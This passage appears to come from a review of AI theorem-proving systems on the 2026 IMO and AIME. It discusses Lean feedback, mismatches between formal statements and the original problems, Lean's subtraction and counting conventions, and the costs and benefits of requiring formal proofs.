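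K2-Horizon averaged 5.7 rounds of correction on the IMO problems and used the most tokens on Problems 3 and 6, the two that Nemotron failed to solve. In its written solution to Problem 3, Xiang finds two groups of pieces whose total lengths differ by very little, imagines each group laid end to end, and cuts each wherever the other has a boundary. This turns the groups into matching pairs of pieces, apart from a small remainder. If the groups have *p* and *q* pieces, it takes at most *p* + *q* − 1 cuts. Halving the other *n* + 1 − *p* − *q* pieces brings the total number of cuts to at most *n*, the limit set by the rules.

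When Leang and colleagues replaced feedback with eight to 16 independent attempts per problem, the system solved only one of the six. This suggests that Lean's error messages helped more than extra sampling did, although the paper doesn't show that the two methods used equal compute.

It is less clear how completely the IMO solutions were formalised. Leang and colleagues noticed gaps between the written arguments and the Lean proofs, so they added a final check by a 375-billion-parameter version of K2-Horizon. They counted a problem as solved only if Lean accepted a proof and this larger model judged that the proof covered the written solution. A former IMO medallist also marked the written solutions.

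However, the paper prints only those written solutions, not the Lean statements or proofs for the IMO problems, so a reader can't check, for example, whether the Lean version of Problem 3 allows Xiang every legal choice of marks. The result is good evidence that a small model can write strong solutions with enough help, but weaker evidence that it has six complete formal proofs.

### When the Lean statement doesn't match the problem

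Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. Suppose a translation of Matilda's problem leaves out the word "smallest" and states only that some valid tiling uses 4048 tiles. This statement is true and has a valid Lean proof, so a system could produce a checked proof for the wrong answer.

Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula. In the natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Showing that one set's size minus another's is 0 therefore doesn't prove that the sizes are equal, because the difference is also 0 when the first set is smaller. Subtracting the sizes as integers avoids this problem. One of mathlib's standard counting functions also gives infinite sets the size 0, so "the number of solutions is 0" is true both when there are no solutions and when there are infinitely many.

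Leang and colleagues tested how often mismatches between statements and problems lead to wrong answers by removing the judge that compares the two. Without the judge, the system produced 11 checked proofs on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, five of them for wrong answers. Three of the five proved a weaker claim or one with the answer built in, one left out an essential part of the problem, and one misdescribed the geometry. With the judge, a run under the same conditions produced 19 checked proofs, all for correct answers.

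The comparison probably understates the problem, because a proof of a weakened statement can still contain the correct answer. Answers also can't be checked this way on Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2026 IMO, which ask only for a proof. For those problems, a model or a person has to judge whether the Lean version matches the original.

Compiling a statement in Lean is a poor test of whether it is faithful to the original problem. In a larger sample of translated AIME problems, about two-thirds of the statements compiled, and the model judge rejected about two-thirds of those. Similarly, some of Seed-Prover 1.5's proofs for problems posed by Paul Erdős turned out to cover only trivial or simplified versions.

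### Should every machine-written proof be formal?

The case for formal proof is strongest when a system generates many attempts, because a model verifier might wrongly accept any of the invalid ones. Extra attempts don't add this risk in Lean if the Lean statement correctly expresses the problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* adds that Lean gives reliable feedback for training. A model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts can't earn that reward with an invalid proof that merely looks convincing.

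One objection to formal proof is that it takes too much compute. *Seed-Prover 1.5* acknowledges that DeepSeekMath-V2 came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average, using about 500 days on one Google TPU chip per problem. The ByteDance team replies that the gap has narrowed, and their results support this. Ordinary-language systems can also use a lot of compute. Nemotron used at least 218 million tokens on each problem of the 2026 IMO, much of it on proofs that its own verifiers then had to check.

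Readability is a harder objection to answer. A Lean proof can run to thousands of lines, and one that goes through all 720 permutations doesn't show why the answer is 396. A written solution can show why, but then someone has to check that it matches the Lean proof. Magenta uses a model for this check, which brings back some of the uncertainty Lean was supposed to remove.

Mismatched statements are easier to manage in olympiads than in research. An olympiad problem is usually a few sentences long, and a person can write its Lean version once, then use it to check every attempt. Reading that statement carefully takes far less work than reading thousands of proofs. In research, the definitions may be new, and mathlib may not yet contain the results a proof needs.

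Requiring a formal proof would be excessive for a short machine-written solution that a marker can read in a few minutes. The requirement makes more sense for a solution selected from hundreds of attempts, especially in combinatorics, where an invalid symmetry argument can look like a routine step.
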